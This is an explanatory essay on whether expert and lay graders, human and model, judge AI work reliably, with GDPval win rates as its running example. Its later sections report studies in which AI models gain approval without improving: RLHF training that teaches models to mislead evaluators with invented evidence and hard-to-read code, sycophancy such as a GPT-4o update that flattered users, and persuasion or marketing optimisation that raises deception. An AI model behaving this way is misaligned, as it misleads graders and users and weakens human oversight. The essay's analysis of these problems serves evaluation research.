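The paper is better known for a different finding, that weak students overestimate themselves. Scientific American has published a statistical criticism of that finding, but the criticism concerns how people rate their own performance, not how they grade others. The grading experiment has other limits. It was small, it used grammar questions, which have an answer key, and even the weak students graded better than chance. The strong students were also mostly grading people who knew less than they did, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have ranked two people who both knew more.

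*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment closer to the problem of the missing deadline. Graduate students in psychology looked for flaws in the methods of four studies and then rated how well they had done. The researchers had varied the number of flaws they planted. Students who had missed many flaws didn't rate themselves lower than students who had missed few, because they couldn't know what they had missed. They lowered their ratings when the researchers told them. Dunning calls such gaps "unknown unknowns", and a grader who has one can be confident and careful and still pick the wrong memo.

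Evidence from grant review only weakly supports the idea that a lack of knowledge is the main cause of poor verdicts. If it were, better-qualified graders should disagree less, but the study that found 33–35% agreement on top applications got almost the same result for reviewers with more and with less expertise. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It found that the factors linked to agreement included reviewers' expertise and experience, and that most of these factors had small effects. But more agreement isn't always a sign of better judgement. The researchers note in their *Registered report protocol* that no reviewer has a complete overview of a field. A specialist who correctly identifies a problem that two generalists missed will lower the agreement figure.

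When co-authors at NeurIPS in 2021 separately ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which of two was better around a third of the time. They knew the papers as well as anyone, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They may have valued different things, such as elegance or practical use, in which case neither was wrong.

### What a comparison can reveal

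Recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. Many people who couldn't find a proof themselves can check one line by line. An analyst who works from advertised rents may not think to look for rent-free periods, but can confirm them in a minute once a summary points to the note on the spreadsheet's last page. So a grader doesn't need to be as good as the author if the work gives its reasons and the grader can check them. Checking reasons helps less with judgements that nobody can verify yet, such as whether the pension fund should sell its shares.

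Seeing two deliverables side by side also helps graders. A grader who reads only Astra's tax memo has no reason to think about August 2027. A grader who also reads Claude's memo sees that only Claude's mentions that date, and can look up the rule.

It works only if at least one deliverable contains the missing point. If both memos leave out the deadline, the grader will decide on other grounds, and the AI may win with advice that a specialist would consider incomplete. The grader also has to check whether an extra deadline is real and relevant. Anna asked about two dates, so a hurried grader could dismiss a third as clutter. An invented deadline would stand out just as much as a real one, and a grader who trusted it would reward the worse memo.

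Most of the studies of human work don't test this benefit of comparison, because the reviewers and wine judges scored items instead of comparing them in pairs. Some of their disagreement came from using the scale differently, which a comparison avoids. Among NeurIPS reviewers, though, differences in harshness made up only about 9% of the variance in scores, while reviewers' particular opinions of particular papers made up 46%. A comparison removes the 9%, but it reduces the 46% only where seeing the other paper would change a reviewer's opinion. Reading one paper rarely helps a reviewer notice what a paper on a different subject left out. Omissions are much easier to notice when comparing two deliverables for the same request, so GDPval's graders may distinguish quality better than conference reviewers do.

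### Outcomes are noisy too

The low correlations with citations also make reviewers seem worse at judging quality than they are. Citations depend on fashion and the size of a field as well as on quality, and Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations miss a paper's influence on industry and public policy. If citations have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, even a perfect reviewer's scores would have a correlation of only 0.5 with citations. If a reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.7 with quality, and the reviewer's errors were unrelated to citations, the correlation with citations would be 0.35. Noise in citations doesn't by itself explain why the correlation was weaker for accepted papers than for rejected ones, but it could if luck affects which good papers become famous more than it affects which weak ones are forgotten.

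The outcome of Anna's sale may not show which memo was better either. If she closes in October 2026 as planned, she pays the same tax whichever memo she read. The difference would show only if the sale fell through and she was still looking for a buyer the following summer.

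## Whether graders reward polish

A grader who can't tell which of two deliverables has the better substance still has to choose one, and may go by polish, which is easier to see. Polish means surface features, such as layout, length, fluency and a confident tone, that can change without changing the substance. For example, a chart can be neat or cramped and show the same numbers.

People who complain that graders reward polish may mean that graders notice it, that it lets some deliverables win that would have lost in a plainer form, or that it changes verdicts more than it should. Only the last complaint counts against a win rate, and it requires a view on how much polish should matter. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of AI models that predict which answers people prefer, proposes that length alone should make no difference between two equally correct answers, and that wordiness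 should never lift a wrong answer above a right one. The first rule would be too strict for layout, because a client is right to prefer the more readable of two correct summaries. But polish shouldn't lift a seriously wrong deliverable above a sound one either.

### GDPval scores by file type

In GDPval, AI models did far worse on plain text than on formatted files. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the win rates from OpenAI's chart but doesn't specify whether they include ties.

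| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | – |
| Spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| Slides | 48% | – |
| Other | 50% | 49% |

The Decoder says layout and visual design probably influence graders, so a neat file would score points even when its content is no better. OpenAI offers no explanation. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain text tends to come from different occupations and kinds of task than files do. Experts may simply be harder to beat on text tasks, perhaps because the wording is most of the job.

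Comparing the two models with each other avoids much of this problem, because both did the same tasks. Claude was 8 points behind GPT-5 on plain text and 9 points ahead on spreadsheets. A difference in occupations could explain why both did badly on text, but it less easily explains why their order reversed on spreadsheets. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute Claude's lead on files to better visual and aesthetic abilities.

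However, a spreadsheet can also be better because its formulas work, and Claude ran in an app with a special feature for creating and analyzing files. The text results probably come from few tasks, since PDFs, spreadsheets and "other" files made up over 80% of deliverables. The figures are consistent with polish changing graders' verdicts, but they don't show whether it changes them too much.

### Why models lost, and a prompt to fix it

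Graders also wrote down their reasons, and Patwardhan and colleagues used a computer to sort these into categories. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and didn't supply it, ignored the data provided or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, although it and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors.

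So graders notice formatting and are willing to give it as a reason, but it is harder to tell how often it decided the verdict. Each comparison received at most one label, while a grader usually weighs several faults. If an attractive layout sways graders without their realizing it, they will give some other reason. A formatting error can also remove information rather than just polish, as when a stray black square hides a digit in a vacancy rate.

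The experiment that raised GPT-5's score by 5 points with a longer prompt and other changes comes closer to testing whether graders reward polish, because the model stayed the same. The prompt required GPT-5 to convert every page and slide to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and run automatic checks for blank pages. GPT-5 also had to compare the deliverable with the request, avoid excess length and keep its covering message to four sentences. The prompt described every formatting error as a "MAJOR ISSUE".

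With the new prompt, GPT-5 visually inspected its work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared from its PDFs, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

The prompt also asked for checks of correctness, and the better tools and the choice among four attempts may have helped too, so the 5 points shouldn't all be credited to appearance. Better formatting could still gain more than 5 points, since nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors. The faults were real, so graders who marked GPT-5 down for them weren't necessarily overrating polish.

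### Adjusting for length and style

Public websites where visitors vote on chatbot answers have far more comparisons than GDPval, which lets researchers estimate the effect of style statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this in 2024 for the best-known such site, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and now Arena). They added style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only style feature, the probability that model A's answer beats model B's is

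P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in length between their answers, and g is the effect of length on votes. The difference is relative to the total:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) therefore count as almost equal in length, with z at 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different, with z at 0.33. The researchers rescale z so that they can compare length with other features, such as the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

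A computer then finds the strengths and style effects that together best fit the votes. It can separate the two because a model's answer is sometimes longer than its rival's and sometimes shorter. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, as if the two answers in each pair had the same style. When Li and colleagues adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features.

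A 2025 update, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives the effect of length as 0.2381, compared with 0.0290 for headings, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold text. A very positive tone helped about as much as headings did, and a negative tone hurt. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes with answers that are one unit longer than its rivals' on the rescaled measure. Its log-odds of winning are 0.405. Subtracting 0.238 for length leaves 0.167, or a win rate of 54%. Length would then account for about 6 of the model's 10 points above 50%.

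Li and colleagues acknowledge that a factor can account for a preference without causing it. Longer answers are often better, for example because they include the reasoning, and the adjustment removes some of that benefit along with any bias. Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting their lawyers' preference for longer answers.

Changing the length on purpose gives better evidence. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a test in which a model grader compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After an adjustment for length much like the one above, the scores were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also brought the test's scores closer to the ranking from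 human votes, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

The remaining gap of nearly 10 points may be fair, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. The experiment shows how far a model grader can be swayed, but people may be harder to sway. Dubois and colleagues note that human graders had similar biases but doubt developers could have exploited them as much.

The preference for length has persisted with newer models than those in these early studies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model graders, people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time. Model graders favored longer answers by 4.7 points more than people did on average, though two small models favored them slightly less than people did. A longer answer can be more relevant, so the Hindi figure isn't an error rate.

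Voting sites now commonly adjust their rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes adjusting for length, formatting and loading time. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's voting site, is more cautious about what adjustment can recover, because some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, and a bias towards a style is hard to separate from a genuine liking for it. GDPval's 2025 win rates are unadjusted shares of verdicts. Adjusting them would be harder than adjusting for style in chatbot answers, because the quality of a slide's layout can't be counted the way headings can.

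### Mistakes that sound right

None of this shows that polish makes people accept poor substance. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing it. The researchers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, then had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on a larger number of general ChatGPT conversations did not improve the models' scores on a test of factual questions. In one example, an imitation model explained a point about machine learning in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a numbered list and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

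Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the imitation models copied ChatGPT's confident, well-structured style but not its accuracy, and that crowd workers without expertise or much time could miss the errors. This is plausible, but the factual test used different questions from the ones the workers saw, so it can't be used to tell how many errors they missed. Some of the workers' approval was also deserved, because the imitation models stayed on task much better than the models they started from.

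In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They had crowd workers mark the errors, and carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer, so caution made sound answers look doubtful.

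Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 in this study. This is weaker evidence, because good answers may come across as more assertive. A further check showed that a general impression can affect factuality ratings. Crowd workers marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different question, even though they were told to judge facts without regard to the question.

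These experiments used very old models, and current models make fewer simple factual errors for a confident tone to hide. Later studies suggest that readers haven't changed as much. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), readers compared an AI-written piece with a human one. Those who thought the AI's piece was no worse mistook its fabricated evidence for real research data. Readers who preferred the human piece also made a mistake, taking off-topic passages for coherent argument. The study used only one pair of texts, so it can't establish how common either mistake is.

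*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares scientific texts with versions an AI model had improved. Readers tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement. However, the effect on clarity was modest (0.38 standard deviations), and many readers preferred the original or had no preference. They were also split on which version seemed more trustworthy. This comparison comes closer to varying polish alone, although rewriting a scientific text can change its meaning.

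### Lay and expert judges of writing

Much of this evidence comes from crowd workers and website visitors, who may spend a minute or two on an answer, whereas GDPval's graders work in the profession and spend over an hour. Research on creative writing gives some idea of how much expertise matters.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested non-experts with poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. According to Nature Asia, 696 people in one experiment rated poems on 14 qualities. Those who didn't know who wrote the poems preferred the AI's. Those who believed a poem was by an AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whoever wrote it, which is a good reason to hide authorship from graders. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI's poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the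 complexity of the human poems for incoherence. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, doesn't accept popularity with non-experts as a sign of good poetry.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier comparisons in which average readers ranked AI writing above human writing, while literary experts preferred professional writers' work. But these studies used different texts as well as different judges, so the texts may explain some of the difference.

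Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had both kinds of reader judge the same kind of material. Writers from leading US graduate programs and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The judges were 28 trained writers, who never saw their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. For writing quality, the trained readers chose the AI's passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. These percentages are conversions of the study's odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82. An odds ratio here compares the odds of choosing the AI's passage with the odds of choosing the human's, so a win rate of p gives

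odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Trained readers also agreed with one another more, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08.

A follow-up study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), examined the reasons judges gave. Lay judges praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' motives and how an image served the passage. But one expert, after learning that a passage they had preferred was by an AI, admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability".

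The experts' preference for human work reversed after Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. Experts then chose the AI's passages 58% of the time, and general readers chose them 70% of the time. Before this training, features such as clichés explained about 16% of the link between how recognizable a passage was as AI writing and how much experts disliked it. Afterwards, they explained almost none. Perhaps the writing had improved by the experts' own standards, or perhaps the experts had relied on signs of AI writing that they could no longer find. The study can't fully separate these possibilities.

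Style is also much of the substance of fiction, so the results apply only partly to office work. They support using professionals as graders, since experts attended to features that lay readers overlooked or disliked. An analyst is likewise better able than a website visitor to look past the layout of a market summary and check its vacancy rates. But experts may judge much as lay readers do on questions they don't know well.

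### When polish is part of the job

Much of what counts as superficial in this evidence is part of doing professional work well. A client has to find the recommendation and read the chart, and may act on the summary only if it looks carefully made. GDPval's golf-club concierge task required a branded PDF, so a plain text file would have failed even if the procedure in it was excellent. Patwardhan and colleagues list structure, style, format and aesthetics among what graders consider, and present this as an advantage of their test.

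The objection is right in many cases, so removing every effect of polish would make a win rate less informative. Earlier work cited in *One Bias After Another* found that corrections for length often go too far and lead to poor performance.

The objection doesn't apply when a layout leads a grader to overlook a serious error. In the invented comparison of market summaries, B was better laid out but gave Prague's vacancy rate as Warsaw's. A grader could reasonably prefer B if the pension fund has little money in either city, but a better chart doesn't make up for the mistake if the fund's largest holding is a landlord in Warsaw. How much polish should count therefore depends on what the deliverable is for, and a grader who knows only the written request may have to guess.

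Polish may also be a less useful clue than it used to be. An analyst who makes a chart carefully has probably checked the numbers too, so someone who judges human work partly by its appearance will often be right. An AI can produce a neat chart in seconds whether or not the numbers are correct, particularly if it has learned in training to win approval. A grader who still relies on appearance will overrate AI work, even if they don't care about neatness for its own sake.

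### Separating polish from substance

The most direct test is to show graders the same content in two formats. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which web pages an AI search agent cites, used a program to turn 113 prose passages into lists with the same words and one sentence per row, so any difference in citations had to come from the layout. Researchers could do something similar with professional work by putting the AI's deliverable and the expert's into the same template before grading. If the AI's win rate then fell from 48% to 40%, for example, its original layout had added 8 percentage points.

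Graders can judge the same words very differently when the form changes. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had one group read pairs of chatbot answers and another group listen to them. With about nine ratings per answer, the groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts. Some of the disagreement was noise, since given how reliable the average ratings were, two groups with identical tastes would probably still have disagreed on at least a fifth of the prompts. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. Speech differs from text in more ways than a plain report differs from a well-formatted one, so the effect of layout alone may be much smaller.

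Putting all the work in a common template shows how much layout affects graders' choices, but not whether a polished layout hides mistakes. To test that, researchers need to vary correctness as well. They could prepare four versions of the market summary, with the vacancy rate right or wrong and the layout plain or polished, and ask graders to compare a correct version with an incorrect one. The results in this table are invented.

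| Correct summary | Incorrect summary | Graders who prefer the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 85% |
| Polished | Polished | 75% |
| Polished | Plain | 95% |
| Plain | Polished | 55% |

The fall from 85% to 55% when only the incorrect summary is polished would show that layout can nearly cancel out the error's effect on verdicts. The fall from 85% to 75% when both are polished would be more worrying. Both summaries look equally good in that case, so the polish must be making graders miss the error more often. A regression on ordinary verdicts can't easily detect this effect, because the two layouts don't differ.

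Another approach is to measure substance separately. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) uses each AI evaluator's score for the candidate's CV alone as the measure of substance, then calculates how much of the variation in scores for full applications comes from substance and how much from style. For market summaries, one group of analysts could score a bare list of the figures and recommendations, and another could compare the finished documents. The list would leave out anything that depends on explanation, so some of what appeared to be style would be clarity.

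All these tests need many verdicts. With one verdict on each of 220 tasks in each format, chance could produce a difference of about 9 points, enough to hide the 8-point effect in the template example. Nine independent verdicts per task would reduce that difference to about 3 points, but grading both formats would take one person about two years.

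## When work is optimised to win approval

Polish makes work look good, while persuasiveness changes what the grader believes about its content. Suppose the market summary relies on advertised rents and ignores the note about rent-free periods. A neat chart might make a grader like the summary more. A sentence explaining that advertised rents are the industry's usual measure could mislead the grader more than the chart, because a grader who had noticed the note might now decide it doesn't matter.

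A summary that is right about falling rents should convince the pension fund. Persuasiveness distorts a win rate only when it raises graders' opinion of work that hasn't improved. The main reason to expect this is how developers train AI models.

### How training can reward hidden errors

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to give answers that people prefer. Raters choose between two answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, usually on the Bradley–Terry scale, where the gap between two scores is the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behavior.

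None of these steps directly checks whether an answer is true. If raters catch a wrong vacancy rate, they choose the other summary, the reward model learns to score such summaries lower, and the trained model makes fewer such mistakes. If raters miss it, training doesn't discourage the mistake. If the missed error also makes the summary more appealing, for instance by supporting a firmer recommendation, training makes such summaries more common. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive people.

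Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the size of this shift for an idealized version of the last step. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y) before training, its probability afterwards is proportional to

p(y) × e^(β × r(y))

where β measures how hard developers push for reward. Suppose a model writes a sound but cautious summary 80% of the time and a confident but wrong one 20% of the time. Raters miss the error and prefer the wrong summary in 60% of comparisons, which makes the gap in reward about 0.41. With β = 1, the share of wrong summaries rises from 20% to 27%. With β = 5, it rises to 65%. But if raters caught the error often enough to prefer the sound summary 60% of the time, the same pressure would cut wrong summaries to about 3%.

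A slight bias in raters' choices can therefore have a large effect in either direction. This training amplifies tendencies the model already has, so it can't make wrong summaries more common in a model that never writes them. In experiments on agreement with users' false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favored agreement, and that the gap in reward predicted whether a model would come to agree more or less.

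### An early test and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human evaluators. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators judged whether the outputs were correct, on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the training. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. Correct verdicts earned them more money.

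| Task | Training signal | Rise in approval | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model based on human judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions | Reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

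The models' accuracy barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more believable evidence, contradicted themselves less, and wrote programs that were harder to read. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set.

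Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had little chance of answering the questions correctly. The training program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the passage. If a model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, the model can only raise its score by giving answers that sound right. When they reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

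The critics blame the missing text for the original result, but one of their own runs doesn't fit that explanation well. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or another change must therefore explain part of the difference. They also didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming task had milder faults, and in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there. In a reply included in that version, the original team argues that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents.

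The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence of what can happen when the people or models that give approval can't check the source material. With the full passages, training for approval instead made the model much more accurate. Professional work could easily have the same problem if raters don't open the files.

### Answers that people like to hear

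Raters may also prefer an answer because they agree with it. A model is sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

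The same researchers also had crowd workers choose between a convincing answer that endorsed a common misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers were judging someone else's conversation with the AI and couldn't look anything up, so this tested persuasion more than flattery. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the false answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

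Later evidence suggests that raters only weakly prefer answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three sets of human preferences. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in two of the sets and 52% in the third. Often this was the right choice because the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Raters recruited in five countries to capture diverse values slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference for agreement seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

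Sycophantic answers can change beliefs more than they change ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered hypothetical disputes and read an AI's response. They rated a sycophantic response 0.63 points higher for quality, against a baseline of about 4.9, but it raised their belief that they were in the right by 2.08 points.

This problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy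 back. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Favorable feedback from users led OpenAI to release a model that it soon judged to be worse. GDPval's graders differ from those users because the AI isn't flattering them. A market summary that tells a manager what they hope to hear may not please another analyst. Sycophancy is therefore probably a smaller problem for win rates than claims that sound right to anyone.

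### More persuasive, less accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained and prompted models to persuade, then checked the accuracy of their claims. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with a model arguing for a particular view. In one experiment, a reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. With open models, this moved opinions 2.32 points further and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

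The trade-off was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to rely on facts and evidence, it became even more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under another prompt.

The number of claims these models made seems to have mattered more to their persuasiveness than whether the claims were false. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims may simply get more of them wrong, and making more claims can still help it persuade listeners who don't notice the errors.

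Listeners mostly didn't notice inaccurate claims in the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was just 0.05. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though, so persuasive models aren't necessarily inaccurate.

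These were short conversations with members of the public, who had less reason to check claims than someone grading a report. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off in commercial writing. When they optimized models to win over simulated customers, sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, even though they had told the models to be truthful. But simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones.

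### How a win rate could rise from 50% to 65%

An invented example shows how much persuasion could do to a win rate. An AI and an expert each write 100 market summaries. The AI's summary is truly better on 40 of them, and on the other 60 it contains an error serious enough that it should lose. Graders prefer the AI's summary unless they catch such an error. The win rate is then

W = t + (1 − t) × m

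where t is the share of tasks on which the AI's work is truly better and m is the share of serious errors that graders miss. At first they miss 10 of the 60, so the AI wins 50 comparisons. After more training, the AI makes just as many errors but defends them better, and graders miss 25. The AI now wins 65.

Its work is no better than before, since it still deserves to win only 40 times. Yet under Thurstone's Case V, the two win rates would imply an improvement of about half a standard deviation. In this example, the share of errors that graders miss rises by 25 percentage points, about as much as it did for the questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

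An AI that had really improved could get the same score. If it made 42 serious errors instead of 60 and graders still missed one in six, it would win 58 comparisons on merit and 7 by mistake.

| | Serious errors | Errors graders miss | Wins | Wins containing a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| After, more persuasive | 60 | 25 | 65 | 38% |
| After, truly better | 42 | 7 | 65 | 11% |

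### Why the improvement may be real

Correct work is usually easier to defend. If a note in a spreadsheet shows that rents are falling, an analyst who says so can cite it, while anyone who reads the note can see the mistake of an analyst who says they are rising. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the truth higher much more often when it came with an explanation. But when Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval, accuracy rose while approval increased only slightly or even fell, partly because the models hadn't learned to explain their answers to questions convincingly. A developer who looked only at approval could have chosen the less accurate model.

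GDPval's graders are also professionals who spend over an hour on each comparison instead of three or ten minutes, so they should catch many errors that hurried raters miss. The extra time helps less if they don't know what to look for, as with the deadline missing from Anna's tax memo. The experiments don't show how often an expert with an hour and the right files would approve a persuasive error, so the error rates from those experiments can't be applied to GDPval.

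Developers train models on more than approval. OpenAI lists correctness among its reward signals, and a program can check many answers in mathematics and coding. Scores have also risen on tests where persuasion should help little. In Mercor's accounting study, models went from below the accountants' average to a perfect score on tasks that required the right numbers. Much of the rise in GDPval scores therefore probably reflects better work, though we can't tell how much from the verdicts alone.

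The most useful evidence would come from a careful check of the deliverables that won. Specialists could search them for serious errors with plenty of time and all the source files, starting from a bare list of figures and recommendations so that the same persuasion doesn't sway them. In the example, specialists checking 50 winning summaries from the newer model would find serious errors in about 19 if the AI had only become more persuasive, and in about 5 if its work had improved. Even a small audit could distinguish these cases, provided that the specialists didn't miss the same errors as the graders.

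The share of errors that graders miss is less informative on its own, because a better model may stop making the obvious errors first. If the AI in the example stopped making 18 errors that graders had always caught, graders would still miss the same 10, but out of 42 errors instead of 60. The share missed would rise from 17% to 24% even though the AI had become no more persuasive. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by counting missed errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

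## Graders' verdicts compared with what happens when the work is used

Auditing the winning deliverables would show how often graders miss serious errors, but using the work is a more direct check. The manager who asked for the market summary has to decide whether to send it to the pension fund on Thursday, and whether it beat another analyst's summary hardly matters to that decision.

A deliverable is fit for use if the person who asked for it would accept it and it would then do its job. Unlike a win, this depends on a fixed standard rather than a rival's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* applies a simple version of this test. A researcher there gave AI systems some of his own tasks and counted one as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. One system moved part of an article onto the organization's newsletter site but made a mess of the footnotes,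 so that task didn't count.

### Winning and being usable

An AI summary can win without being usable. If the expert's summary left out half of the twelve cities, an AI summary that covered them all would probably win, even if it recommended a sale that the fund's rules forbid. Usable work can also lose, since other experts considered many of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost in GDPval to be acceptable.

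Thurstone's model can show how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the quality of experts' work has a standard deviation of one point, and clients reject anything more than two points below the experts' average. Clients then reject about 2% of the experts' deliverables. The table gives the results for four invented AIs.

| AI's average quality | Variation in AI's quality | Win rate | Deliverables that clients reject |
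|---|---|---|---|
| Same as experts' | Same as experts' | 50% | 2% |
| 1 point higher | Same as experts' | 76% | 0.1% |
| 1 point higher | Three times experts' | 62% | 16% |
| 1 point lower | Same as experts' | 24% | 16% |

The AI that wins 62% of its comparisons and the AI that wins 24% both produce unusable work about one time in six. An employer who saw only the win rates would choose the first and might be surprised by how much of its work was unusable.

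The clients' standard matters as much as the variation in quality. If clients accepted only work at least one point above the experts' average, they would reject 84% of the deliverables from an AI exactly as good as the experts, even though it would win half of its comparisons with them. They would also reject 84% of the experts' deliverables, so a low acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that AI is worse than people.

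### Research ideas before and after the experiments

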